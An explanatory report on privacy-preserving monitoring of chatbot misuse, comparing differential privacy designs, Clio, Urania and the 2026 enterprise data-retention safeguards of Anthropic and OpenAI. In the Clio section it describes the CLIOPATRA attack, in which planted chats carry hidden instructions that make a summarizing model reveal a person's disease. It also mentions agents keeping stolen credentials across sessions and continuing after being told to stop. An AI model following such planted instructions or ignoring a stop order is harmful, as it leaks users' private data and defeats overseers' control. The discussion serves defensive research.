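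The guarantee is only event-level, and Li and colleagues suggest splitting the budget to cover longer periods, which would make the noise far larger. They also point out that rare items are often the most sensitive. Someone might not mind being known to watch popular films, for example, but want to hide an interest in obscure ones. Their method gains accuracy on common items by spending as little of the budget as possible on rare ones, whereas a developer looking for rare harms needs accuracy on the rare items.

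### Voting on invented examples

Apple found a way around the problem of wording. In April 2025 it announced the method for improving features that handle whole emails, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025). Only users who had opted in to share device analytics took part. Apple describes these steps:

1. A language model writes many artificial emails on a range of topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
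2. Apple turns each one into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its user's recent emails and finds the closest artificial one.
4. The device sends a noisy vote for that example. Apple sees which examples win across all devices, but not how any one device voted.
5. Apple can write variations on the winners, for example with soccer instead of tennis, and run another round.

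Two emails about a tennis match can now count as the same thing even if they share no words, and the real emails never leave the device.

A developer could use the same method to look for suspected harms. Staff would write perhaps 1,000 short examples, such as a chatbot agreeing that a user should stop taking prescribed medication, or helping someone hide an eating disorder from their family. Each device would then vote for the example closest to its user's conversations. The developer could check for a new harm the day after someone thought of it, without training a classifier or reading anyone's conversations.

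Apple's scheme would need some changes to monitor harm. Apple's devices check a small sample of recent emails, but a similar sample of conversations could easily miss a user's only dangerous one. The device should instead check every conversation in the period and vote for a harm if any of them comes close enough to it. It also needs the option to vote for "none of these", because otherwise users with no harmful conversations would still have to vote for a harm. With these changes the scheme is a classifier with 1,000 categories, and like other classifiers it will misclassify some conversations.

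The noise also limits this method as it would any list of 1,000 categories. With 100 million devices voting at ε = 1, an example needs votes from about 0.13% of them to stand out. With one million devices, it needs about 1.3%. A harm affecting 0.05% of users would not stand out in either case, even if one of the examples described it perfectly.

Harms for which nobody has written an example are harder to detect. Suppose users begin to rely on a chatbot in some damaging way that the company hasn't anticipated. Their devices vote for the nearest example, perhaps "asks for advice about a friend", or for "none of these". In the first case, the new harm adds a few votes to a harmless category, where nobody will look for it. Further rounds don't help much, because they produce variations on the winning examples, and the new harm isn't among those. Clio's clustering can find such a pattern, but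 it has to read the conversations themselves to do so.

Watching the share of "none of these" votes would help a little. The developer would learn from a sudden rise that people are doing something new, but not what it is, and a holiday or a big news story could cause the same rise.

For its emoji search, Apple promises a mathematical guarantee that "unique or rare prompts aren't discovered", and it says that the email method uses very similar protections. This guarantee protects someone who types a private joke into an emoji generator, but it would also hide inputs from the first few hundred people hurt by a new kind of failure, because those inputs are rare too. A developer who keeps the same promise will have to learn about these people another way, such as from their complaints.

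## Adding the noise after reports are combined

Local noise makes rare harms hard to find because each device has to add enough noise to hide its own answer. Most of that noise becomes unnecessary if a third party, or a machine the developer can't inspect, combines the answers before noise is added.

Suppose again that 1,000 of a million users show a harm, and that whatever the developer receives has to satisfy ε = 1. The error in the count depends on who does the combining:

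| Design | Who combines the reports | Standard error of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Local noise | The developer | 960 |
| Shuffling | A separate organization that removes names and mixes the reports | 7.6 |
| Secure aggregation | The phones themselves, using secret numbers that cancel out | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| TEE | A sealed program on the developer's server | 1.4 |

At five standard errors, the detection limit falls from about 4,800 people with local noise to about 38 with shuffling and seven in a TEE.

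### Shuffling

A shuffler is a relay that also waits for a large batch of reports and puts them in random order. Google's Prochlo system (2017) works in the usual way. Devices encode their answers, the shuffler mixes them, and the developer analyzes the batch.

Without names or an order, a batch of yes-or-no answers reveals only the number of yeses, so the devices together need just enough false answers to hide one person's effect on that number. In *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (2019), each device nearly always tells the truth and occasionally sends a random bit. For a million users and ε = 1, a 58-in-a-million chance of a false answer from each device is enough. About 58 unaffected users then say "yes", give or take 7.6. If 1,000 users are affected, the developer receives about 1,058 yeses and subtracts 58. The guarantee is slightly looser than with ordinary coin flips,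 because the e^ε limit may fail with a probability of about one in a billion. A billion users would also need only about 58 false answers in total, so the error doesn't grow with the population.

But users' privacy now depends almost entirely on the shuffler, because each report on its own has an ε of about 9.8. If the shuffler passes on the names, about 95% of the people who said "yes" are true cases.

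A more cautious developer could have the devices randomize at ε = 4. The error rises to 138, but shuffling lowers the batch's ε to about 0.04, an effect that *Amplification by Shuffling* describes. Users would still have the ε = 4 guarantee if the shuffler were dishonest.

Bian and colleagues point out that a secure shuffler is hard to build. They add that accuracy close to the theoretical best seems to require many messages from each user.

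### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation needs no shuffler, because the phones disguise their answers in a way that only the total can undo:

1. Pairs of phones hide their answers with shared secret numbers that cancel out, as in the two-phone example from Pathegama and colleagues.
2. Each phone also adds a tiny share of the privacy noise.
3. The server adds up all the reports, which leaves the true total plus the noise.

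With a million phones and ε = 1, each phone can draw its share of the noise from a distribution that almost always gives zero. On average, only about one phone in the million draws anything else. The total still has the same noise as if a trusted party had added it, with a standard error of about 1.4.

A phone's own noise therefore gives it almost no protection, so users have to trust that enough of the other phones are real. A dishonest server could invent 999,999 phones, subtract their answers from the total and read the one real phone's answer. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, cite this weakness to fake participants as a reason some systems spread noise across the phones. Even then, the real phones have to supply enough noise, so if up to half of the phones might be fake, each real one has to add a double share, and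 the error rises to 2.0.

If a phone loses its connection, the other phones have to help the server remove the secret numbers that no longer cancel out. Bian and colleagues rejected such cryptographic schemes for their own system because the extra communication would strain cheap phones.

Two servers can do the same job with less work for the phones. A phone whose answer is 1 picks a random number, say 734, and sends 734 to one server and −733 to the other. Real systems wrap the numbers around, like hours on a clock, so that neither share reveals anything by itself. Each server adds up its shares, and the sum of the two totals is the true count. If each server adds its own noise in case the other one doesn't, the error is again 2.0. Users have to trust the two operators not to combine the shares they receive from each phone.

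### Google's provably private insights

With a TEE, the developer can run the whole analysis on its own server and still see only the result. In October 2025 Google announced such a system for Recorder, an app that transcribes and summarizes recordings on Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that it takes a subset of transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". It works like this:

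1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use.
2. A key service, which itself runs in a TEE, manages the decryption keys. Before uploading, the phone checks that the service's code and the access policy both appear in a public log. This stops Google from quietly giving one phone a different policy from everybody else's.
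3. The key service releases keys only to programs on the policy's list that are running in a TEE.
4. There, a small language model called Gemma 3 4B reads each transcript and assigns it to a topic, such as reminders or business meetings. The system resets the model after every transcript.
5. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the topics and adds noise. Only these noisy totals leave the TEE.

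Google has published the code, so outsiders can build the programs themselves and compare them with the log.

The key service also keeps a record of which uploads the system has already used. Without this record, Google could request the same total a hundred times and average out the noise. Google couldn't get around this by wiping the record, because that would also erase the keys.

The most useful feature for harm monitoring is that the developer can change the question without updating the app. Lagzdin and Ramage give the example "is the user frustrated?", but a developer could just as easily ask whether the user seems suicidal. The privacy guarantee holds for any question, so the access policy doesn't include the question. Outsiders can check how much noise the system adds, but they may not be able to tell from the log what the developer is counting.

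The noise is so small that the classifier becomes the main source of error. With a million users, if the classifier's false positive rate drifts by 0.01 percentage points, the count changes by about 70 times the standard error from the noise. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, and Cheu and colleagues are working on running models above 20 billion parameters on GPUs with similar protections.

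They also admit several limits:

- Side channels. The operator can still observe the length of the encrypted data, how long the programs take and which parts of memory they use. This would matter for a harm monitor that sends only flagged conversations to a second, slower classifier, since the extra time could reveal which uploads the first one flagged. Both classifiers should run on every upload.
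- The privacy unit. The system protects each upload, not each user. At ε = 1 per upload, somebody who sends 30 transcripts has a total of 30. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder figures as having "user-level ε = 1", which is right only if each user contributes a single upload to them. Cheu and colleagues say that developers who want a guarantee per user and week must schedule the uploads carefully, and plan to have the server group uploads by user inside the TEE.
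- Trust in the hardware. The design assumes that the chip's manufacturer doesn't cooperate with the operator.
- Deletion. The key service erases old keys, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on time.

If the hardware fails, an attacker gets whole transcripts, whereas a server that collects locally randomized reports holds only noisy answers. A phone could limit the damage by classifying the text on the device and uploading only an encrypted label. Cheu and colleagues prefer the server because models that fit on a phone are less accurate and slow the phone down.

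The system can also choose the caps on contributions automatically. It uses a random part of the uploads to estimate the 83rd percentile, with noise, and the rest to compute the totals. The cap needs noise too, as an attack in the paper shows. Suppose Alice's data belongs either to the group "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes her upload with 82 fake ones that belong to one group and 17 that belong to two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of groups, the 83rd value always equals Alice's, so an exact percentile would reveal whether her data belongs to "embarrassing".

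The 83rd percentile is a poor cap for abuse monitoring. In the earlier example, where 100 scripts each sent 10,000 flagged messages, it would remove almost all of their volume. Central noise is small enough to allow a far higher cap, so the developer should set one by hand instead.

Recorder remains a modest test. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, a June 2026 talk by Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, still used Recorder as its real-world example.

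### Weekly totals from half a billion phones

Mayfly, Google's system for travel statistics, is simpler and much larger. It has no TEE, so users have to trust Google not to log individual reports. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't rigorously prevent such logging.

Each phone uploads its capped summary after the week ends and records what it has sent, so no trip counts twice. The server accepts late reports for a grace period, then releases the noisy totals for that week. The guarantee is ε = 2 per device per week, which adds up to ε = 104 over a year.

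A harm monitor built this way would be slow, because a problem that starts on Monday can't show up until the week and the grace period are over. It also couldn't measure past harm, because Mayfly accepts only queries about future weeks. A developer who learns today that last month's model was faulty couldn't use it to count the people affected. Bian and colleagues chose this design because a system that keeps no history is much less useful to anyone who wants to spy on a user's past.

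The team spent much of its effort on handling quantities of very different sizes. A flight covers thousands of kilometers and a walk perhaps two, so noise large enough to hide a flight would obscure the walks. Mayfly divides each quantity by a typical large value for that kind of travel, applies a single cap and a single level of noise, and then scales the totals back up. At ε = 2, this reduced the average relative error in the number of trips from 19.5% to 2.8%. A developer could use the same method to collect minutes of use and numbers of flagged messages together.

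But the 2.8% figure excludes every combination of region, direction and type of travel with fewer than 2,000 contributing devices, and the published statistics omit values below a threshold. Leaving out small values has little effect on an estimate of a city's carbon emissions, but those values may be the ones a harm monitor needs.

At this scale, phones missing from the data can distort the results more than the noise does. When an early version ran only on phones that were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, it reached 49% of eligible devices overall in a week, but only 20% in India. Lighter software and looser conditions raised the overall figure to 93%.

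### Central noise can still lose rare topics

All these designs are excellent at counting something the developer has already named. With one category per user and ε = 1, central noise gives each count a standard error of about 2.8, however long the list of categories is. If none of 100 listed harms affects anybody, the largest estimate will typically be about nine people, compared with 4,800 under local noise.

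Finding topics that nobody has named is much harder. Urania, the Google Research pipeline that clusters conversations, does this in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in a sentence, and another model turns the sentence into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means, a standard clustering method, chooses the cluster centers. Each conversation joins the nearest one.
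3. The system skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For the others, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200, and the system counts the keywords with noise.
4. A language model writes a description of each cluster from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

The team ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a pipeline without privacy noise. Topic coverage is the share of the ordinary pipeline's topics that Urania also found:

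| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at a clustering ε of 10 to about 300 at an ε of 2. The team calls the second setting "high privacy", but its total ε is 5 per conversation once the ε for cluster sizes and for choosing the keyword list is included. So even a fairly weak guarantee removed more than 90% of the clusters.

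*Urania* identifies private clustering as a primary cause. As ε falls, the algorithm finds fewer usable cluster centers and places many far from any data, so some attract no conversations.

A simple private method shows why small topics suffer most. To find the center of a cluster, it adds up the embeddings, adds noise and divides by the number of conversations. Each embedding is a list of 768 numbers with a total length of 1. At ε = 2, each of the 768 sums needs noise with a standard deviation of roughly 2, which gives the noise a total length of about 55. Divided by 10,000 conversations, this moves the center by 0.006, which is nothing. Divided by 150, it moves the center by 0.37, and divided by 30, by 1.8, which is further than the length of any embedding. (Urania's algorithm is more sophisticated, but it also has to hide each conversation's effect on the centers.)

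However, the experiment can't show how much of the loss is due to clustering, because the ε for keywords fell at the same time. Among 200 keywords that never occur in a cluster, the largest noisy count is about 5 when the keyword ε is 5, and about 26 when it is 1. At an ε of 1, a real keyword therefore has to appear in more than about 26 of the sampled conversations to stand out. That would spoil the descriptions of many small clusters even if their centers were perfect.

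Other results also suggest that clustering doesn't explain all of the lost topic coverage. Going from a clustering ε of 10 to 8 removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. With the privacy settings unchanged, different ways of building the keyword list gave coverage between 45% and 59%. Even without noise, the pipeline missed 9% of the topics. Clustering is clearly responsible for the missing clusters, but measuring how much of the lost coverage it explains would require varying one ε at a time.

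Urania can misfile a conversation when its topic is missing from the keyword list, whatever the value of ε. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", presumably because "Russian" wasn't on the list. A new kind of harm could go unnoticed in a general category for the same reason.

Google has since used Urania on its own chatbot. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. It reports results for about 800 clusters, such as generating Met Gala outfits and designing restaurant menus. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation.

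The team also drew the conversations at random from a larger pool, which may explain why ε is so small despite the earlier test. Sampling itself protects a conversation if an attacker doesn't know whether it is in the sample. For example, an analysis with ε = 3.7 on a random one-thousandth of all conversations has an ε of about 0.04 for the whole pool. The paper doesn't give its sampling rate, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from sampling.

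Sampling also leaves fewer cases of a rare harm to find. If a harm occurs in 1,000 conversations and the developer samples one in a thousand, it will see one case on average. The team also dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, so a topic had to make up at least 1 in 42,000 of the sample to appear.

The study also doesn't show that Urania can find something unexpected. For social media images, the team kept only clusters that matched trends already reported in the press, on social media or in blog posts. It didn't measure how many topics the noise removed.

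### Clio's informal protections

Anthropic's Clio produces richer descriptions than Urania because its summarizing model works from summaries of the conversations instead of a few noisy keywords. Formal guarantees are hard to apply to such text, so Tamkin and colleagues rely on minimum cluster sizes and a final privacy check instead. Each cluster must include a minimum number of different accounts as well as conversations, and the models that write the summaries and descriptions are instructed to leave out private information. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the final descriptions contained no private information.

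Clio is also fairly accurate. The team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, with 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model's tendency to avoid engaging with such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse. Reviewers manually checked 200 summaries of real conversations and found 96% of them accurate.

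These tests provide little evidence about rare harms, since each artificial topic had about 1,000 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

*Urania* objects that nobody can say exactly what privacy Clio guarantees. Clio's privacy depends on how well a particular model follows instructions, such as to leave out names, and a later model may follow them differently. Knop and Liu argue that this makes such systems difficult to maintain and audit.

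The Urania paper gives only weak evidence that Clio-like systems leak more. Its experiment ran both pipelines 200 times on 100 artificial conversations, including one sensitive conversation in half the runs. An attack then used the resulting descriptions to guess whether the sensitive conversation was there. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified version of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 200 runs, chance alone moves each score by about 0.04, so the two results are practically the same.

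*CLIOPATRA* makes a much stronger case with an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and some of their symptoms, and wants to learn which disease they have. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 chats that contain those details and hidden instructions for the models. If the person's own chat lands in the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50, and the summarizing model follows the instructions and names the disease. Otherwise, Clio drops the cluster.

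When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio used Claude models, the attack extracted the disease from 26% of the target chats in a dataset of 1,000 chats, 8% in one of 10,000, and 2% in one of 100,000. The attacker named a disease only when confident, and was right every time. The targets were artificial medical chats, and real runs of Clio can cover a million conversations, so the share at risk in practice is probably smaller.

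Differential privacy is designed to withstand this kind of attack, because its guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote all the other records. Urania, for example, adds noise to the size of each cluster. With an ε of 1 for this step, a cluster of 50 is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to pass the size check as one of 49, so its appearance in the output reveals little about the fiftieth chat.

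Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. According to *CLIOPATRA*, Anthropic began a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, and reported that an independent audit had failed to reidentify any users. *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries, and that opening the system to researchers makes such an attack more likely.

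For safety work, Anthropic turns off much of this protection. Tamkin and colleagues write that the safety runs have no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, and that a small number of authorized employees can trace the results back to individual accounts.

Some of these safety uses would probably have worked with central noise. For one of them, the team compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster with how harmful a language model rated those conversations. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, but wrongly flagged many requests for help with job applications, as well as combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. This comparison needs only two averages per cluster, which a developer could publish with very little noise if the clusters were large.

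Other uses depended on knowing which accounts the conversations came from. Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and banned them.

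## Harms that show only when records are linked

Anthropic could ban the spam accounts because its staff could trace the requests back to them. Even an exact total of the requests would not have identified the accounts. For some harms, the developer can't tell what to count until it has compared several records.

Axios reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a student or the company's own security team, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack.

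### Two ordinary questions

Suppose that 1% of a million users ask the first kind of question in a month, 1% ask the second, and the two are unrelated. Then 10,000 people ask each kind, and about 100 ask both by chance. Adding 20 attackers who also ask both brings that total to about 120.

Each total rises from 10,000 to 10,020. Such totals vary by about 100 through chance alone, so nobody would notice the difference, even without privacy noise. Linking each user's own conversations raises the number who asked both from 100 to 120, which is still weak evidence. Checking whether both questions concern the same company works much better. If ordinary users' questions are spread evenly over 1,000 companies, a chance match happens about once in ten months, and the 20 attackers stand out. (In reality some security staff would match too, because they ask about their own employer.)

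A user's device could do this linking and send one noisy bit. At ε = 1, the estimate would be 20 people, give or take 960. With central noise it would be 20, give or take 1.4. The developer would then know that something was wrong, but would not know which users to stop.

If the attackers use one set of accounts for the first question and another for the second, no device records the whole pattern. A trusted machine with access to every account could count campaigns instead of users, but the count would be only one, and noise of 1.4 would hide it.

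Keeping names on the noisy reports and linking those doesn't help either. If every user sends a randomized answer to each question at ε = 1, about 75,000 accounts will answer "yes" to both, including only about 11 of the 20 attackers, and the two answers will already have used a total ε of 2. Local differential privacy is designed to stop anyone from picking people out by what they typed, and that protection covers attackers too.

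Real cases have the same structure. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organizations. One AI agent assigned parts of the work to other agents and saved stolen credentials from one session to the next. Requests made with a company's stolen access key look normal one at a time, and only a comparison with the account's usual behavior reveals the theft. If an agent keeps working after its user has told it to stop, its actions look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the instruction.

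### The dispute over retention

Anthropic's first response was to require business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements to accept 30 days of storage of their records, starting with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and did not affect consumer plans because the company already kept those conversations.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company needs to store data for "a meaningful period of time" and compare it across sessions and accounts, because it can't catch the most sophisticated misuse by checking each interaction and then discarding it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic doesn't argue that this period has to be 30 days. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic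 called retention "essential" and expected the policy to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

Instead of following Anthropic, OpenAI announced on August 19 that it would keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only when several interactions are read together, but objected that mandatory retention conflicts with many customers' security obligations and with promises they have made to the people they serve. The Wall Street Journal read the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

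Most of those customers accepted that somebody had to monitor for misuse. Their two main complaints were about data storage and about who reads the flagged material. A company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Banks, law firms and drug companies also work under rules about who may see non-public information, privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Their own staff are already trained and cleared to see this material, unlike Anthropic's reviewers.

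Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, after working on it with more than 100 customers, whom Help Net Security calls a self-selected group of large buyers. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review the flags.

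In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. This is hard to reconcile with calling retention essential, unless Anthropic considered these customers unusually safe or was willing to accept weaker detection for a few months.

Anthropic and OpenAI now disagree much less than they did in August. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the August dispute was about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds both. Gogia also noted that no system can detect behavior over time without storing something, so the remaining choice is where to store it.

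### What the companies have released

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by November 24. Eligible organizations can use it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. The cloud provider, rather than Anthropic, runs the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments.

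OpenAI began a phased release of Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's documentation now lists it as an option for customers with zero data retention. The documentation also cites Appendix A of the system's technical white paper, so the paper OpenAI promised for September seems to have been published.

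Convective describes how the system stores data:

1. A classifier refers an interaction for further review, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not set it to expire sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.

A customer with "zero data retention" (ZDR) may therefore hold 30 days of its own conversations, because the promise covers only what OpenAI keeps. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, as a legal exception.

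Neither system covers ordinary consumers. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning and psychosis are for ChatGPT users, and Private Safety Processing doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.

### Who holds the text and who can act

Here is how the two systems compare with local differential privacy on a user's device:

| | Local differential privacy | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing under ZDR |
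|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Noisy answers, on the developer's server | Prompts and responses, in the customer's cloud | Flagged or sampled prompts and responses, in the customer's cloud |
| Who can read it | The developer's staff | The customer's staff and the provider's automated systems | The customer's staff and OpenAI's automated systems |
| What leaves | One randomized answer per report | An alert without prompts or responses, to the customer | A full alert to the customer, and its category and severity to OpenAI |
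| What someone can act on | An estimated total | A pattern that the customer can investigate | The same, and OpenAI can take action against the customer |

Neither company's announcement mentions differential privacy. Their systems restrict who can read the text, while differential privacy limits what anybody can learn from the output. An alert is useful only if it is accurate and tied to a particular customer, so noise would defeat its purpose. Suppose 20 of 10,000 customers have an alert, and each customer's software randomizes its report of whether there is one at ε = 1. OpenAI would see about 2,700 flagged customers, only about 15 of whom would actually have an alert.

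Convective observes that OpenAI's promise covers its personnel but not its systems. The automated monitor still has to read the text, so the customer has to trust the program and every later version of it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses tools that could provide evidence that such promises are kept, including hardware protections and ways to prove remotely which program is running. Tetali's abstract for *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates, appeals and trust boundaries among the challenges.

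What the system stores also limits what it can link. Suppose an attacker has ten conversations that each look harmless to the classifier, and the system keeps a random 10% of such conversations. The chance that it keeps at least two of the ten to compare is only about 26%. (The 10% rate is made up, and OpenAI's index might contain enough information to connect some conversations without their text.) A system that keeps everything doesn't have this problem, but an attacker can still spread the work over time. If the attacker takes one step every ten days, no 30-day window contains more than three steps. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long its window is.

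Customer-held storage also makes records harder to link, because an attacker who uses keys stolen from three customers leaves evidence in three separate clouds. Both companies discuss misuse across accounts in their announcements, but neither explains whether the monitor can connect accounts that belong to different customers.

The systems also differ in what happens when the customer is the culprit. OpenAI can act on an alert's category and severity, although a customer may have to hand over the text it was trying to protect to prove its innocence. In its announcement, Anthropic describes a system that sends flags to the customer but doesn't explain what happens if the customer ignores them. Under some existing zero-retention agreements, however, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy.

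### Publishing noisy counts of alerts

Noise would be more useful in what these companies tell the public. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals between July and December 2025, and doesn't mention added noise. Central noise at ε = 1 would change each figure by one or two, far less than the rounding. Local noise would serve no purpose here, because Anthropic already knows which accounts it banned.

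The case for noise is stronger when the counts are small. Suppose OpenAI published exact figures by country and industry, and reported one severe biological alert among a country's four drug companies. The three companies without an alert could work out who had it. With central noise at ε = 1, they couldn't be sure there had been an alert, but neither could the public. The noisy table would be informative only for groups with a dozen or more flagged customers.

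The published number should count customers instead of alerts, because one malfunctioning agent might set off hundreds of alerts and the noise would have to be large enough to hide them all. Quarterly reports at ε = 1 would add up to ε = 4 a year for a customer that appears in all of them.

A count of alerts includes false alarms, so a count of confirmed cases would be more meaningful. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers' own staff confirm the cases, so customers would have to report the results. If 1,000 customers each sent a randomized yes or no at ε = 1, the standard error of the count would be about 30. If 50 of them had a confirmed case, the estimate would be 50, give or take 30, which is below the detection limit of about 150. Secure aggregation would reduce the standard error to between 1.4 and 2.0 without revealing any customer's answer to Anthropic.

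### Protecting most users while searching for a few

Public counts still don't stop an attacker. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, question whether everyone needs the same privacy guarantee. They divide a population into targets, such as members of a terrorist group, and protected people, who are everybody else. Only the protected people get a formal guarantee. Applied to misuse of an AI model, a search of this kind could work as follows:

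1. Investigators start with an account that they know belongs to the campaign.
2. A program scores other accounts by their links to it, such as shared credentials or servers, and adds noise to the scores.
3. Investigators examine the account with the highest noisy score to establish whether it is a target.
4. If it is, they add it to the list, and the program uses its links to update the scores. Then they repeat the process.

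Because of the noise, the final list of targets hardly depends on any one protected person's data. Someone who sees the list, or who the authorities arrest, learns little about anyone who isn't on it. Suppose an ordinary account can change only one score, and by at most 1. At ε = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 is enough to hide that account's influence on one round of scores, while an account with a score of 20 will still rank near the top. Repeated rounds use more of the privacy budget.

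The argument for this approach is that giving everyone the same protection is wasteful. In the example with two questions, protecting 999,980 people with local differential privacy also hides 20 attackers. A targeted search could find the attackers and still guarantee limits on what the results reveal about everyone else. However, someone has to hold the linked records, as in central differential privacy, and the guarantee doesn't protect users from that party. The investigators also learn about every innocent person they examine.

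With the classifier from the earlier examples (90% recall and one false flag per 1,000 users), investigators would have to examine about 1,018 accounts, about 1,000 of them belonging to innocent users, to find 18 of the 20 attackers. More accurate scores would shorten the list, but someone would still have to read innocent users' conversations.

The more basic objection is that someone must decide who counts as a target. The mathematics works equally well whether the targets are people planning an attack or people who criticize the government. Anyone wrongly classed as a target loses the guarantee altogether. Anthropic has granted 1,700 appeals, so enforcement decisions can be wrong. The error rate can't be worked out from that number, because most banned users don't appeal and the company itself decides the appeals. People with access to linked records may also search for targets of their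 own. The Next Web reports that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

OpenAI can already do a limited form of targeted search, without adding noise. Under a policy called Safety Retention, it can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a specific customer for particular models if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI decides when this is necessary, but it must notify the customer in writing beforehand. This notice gives an innocent customer a chance to object or leave, but it also warns an attacker.
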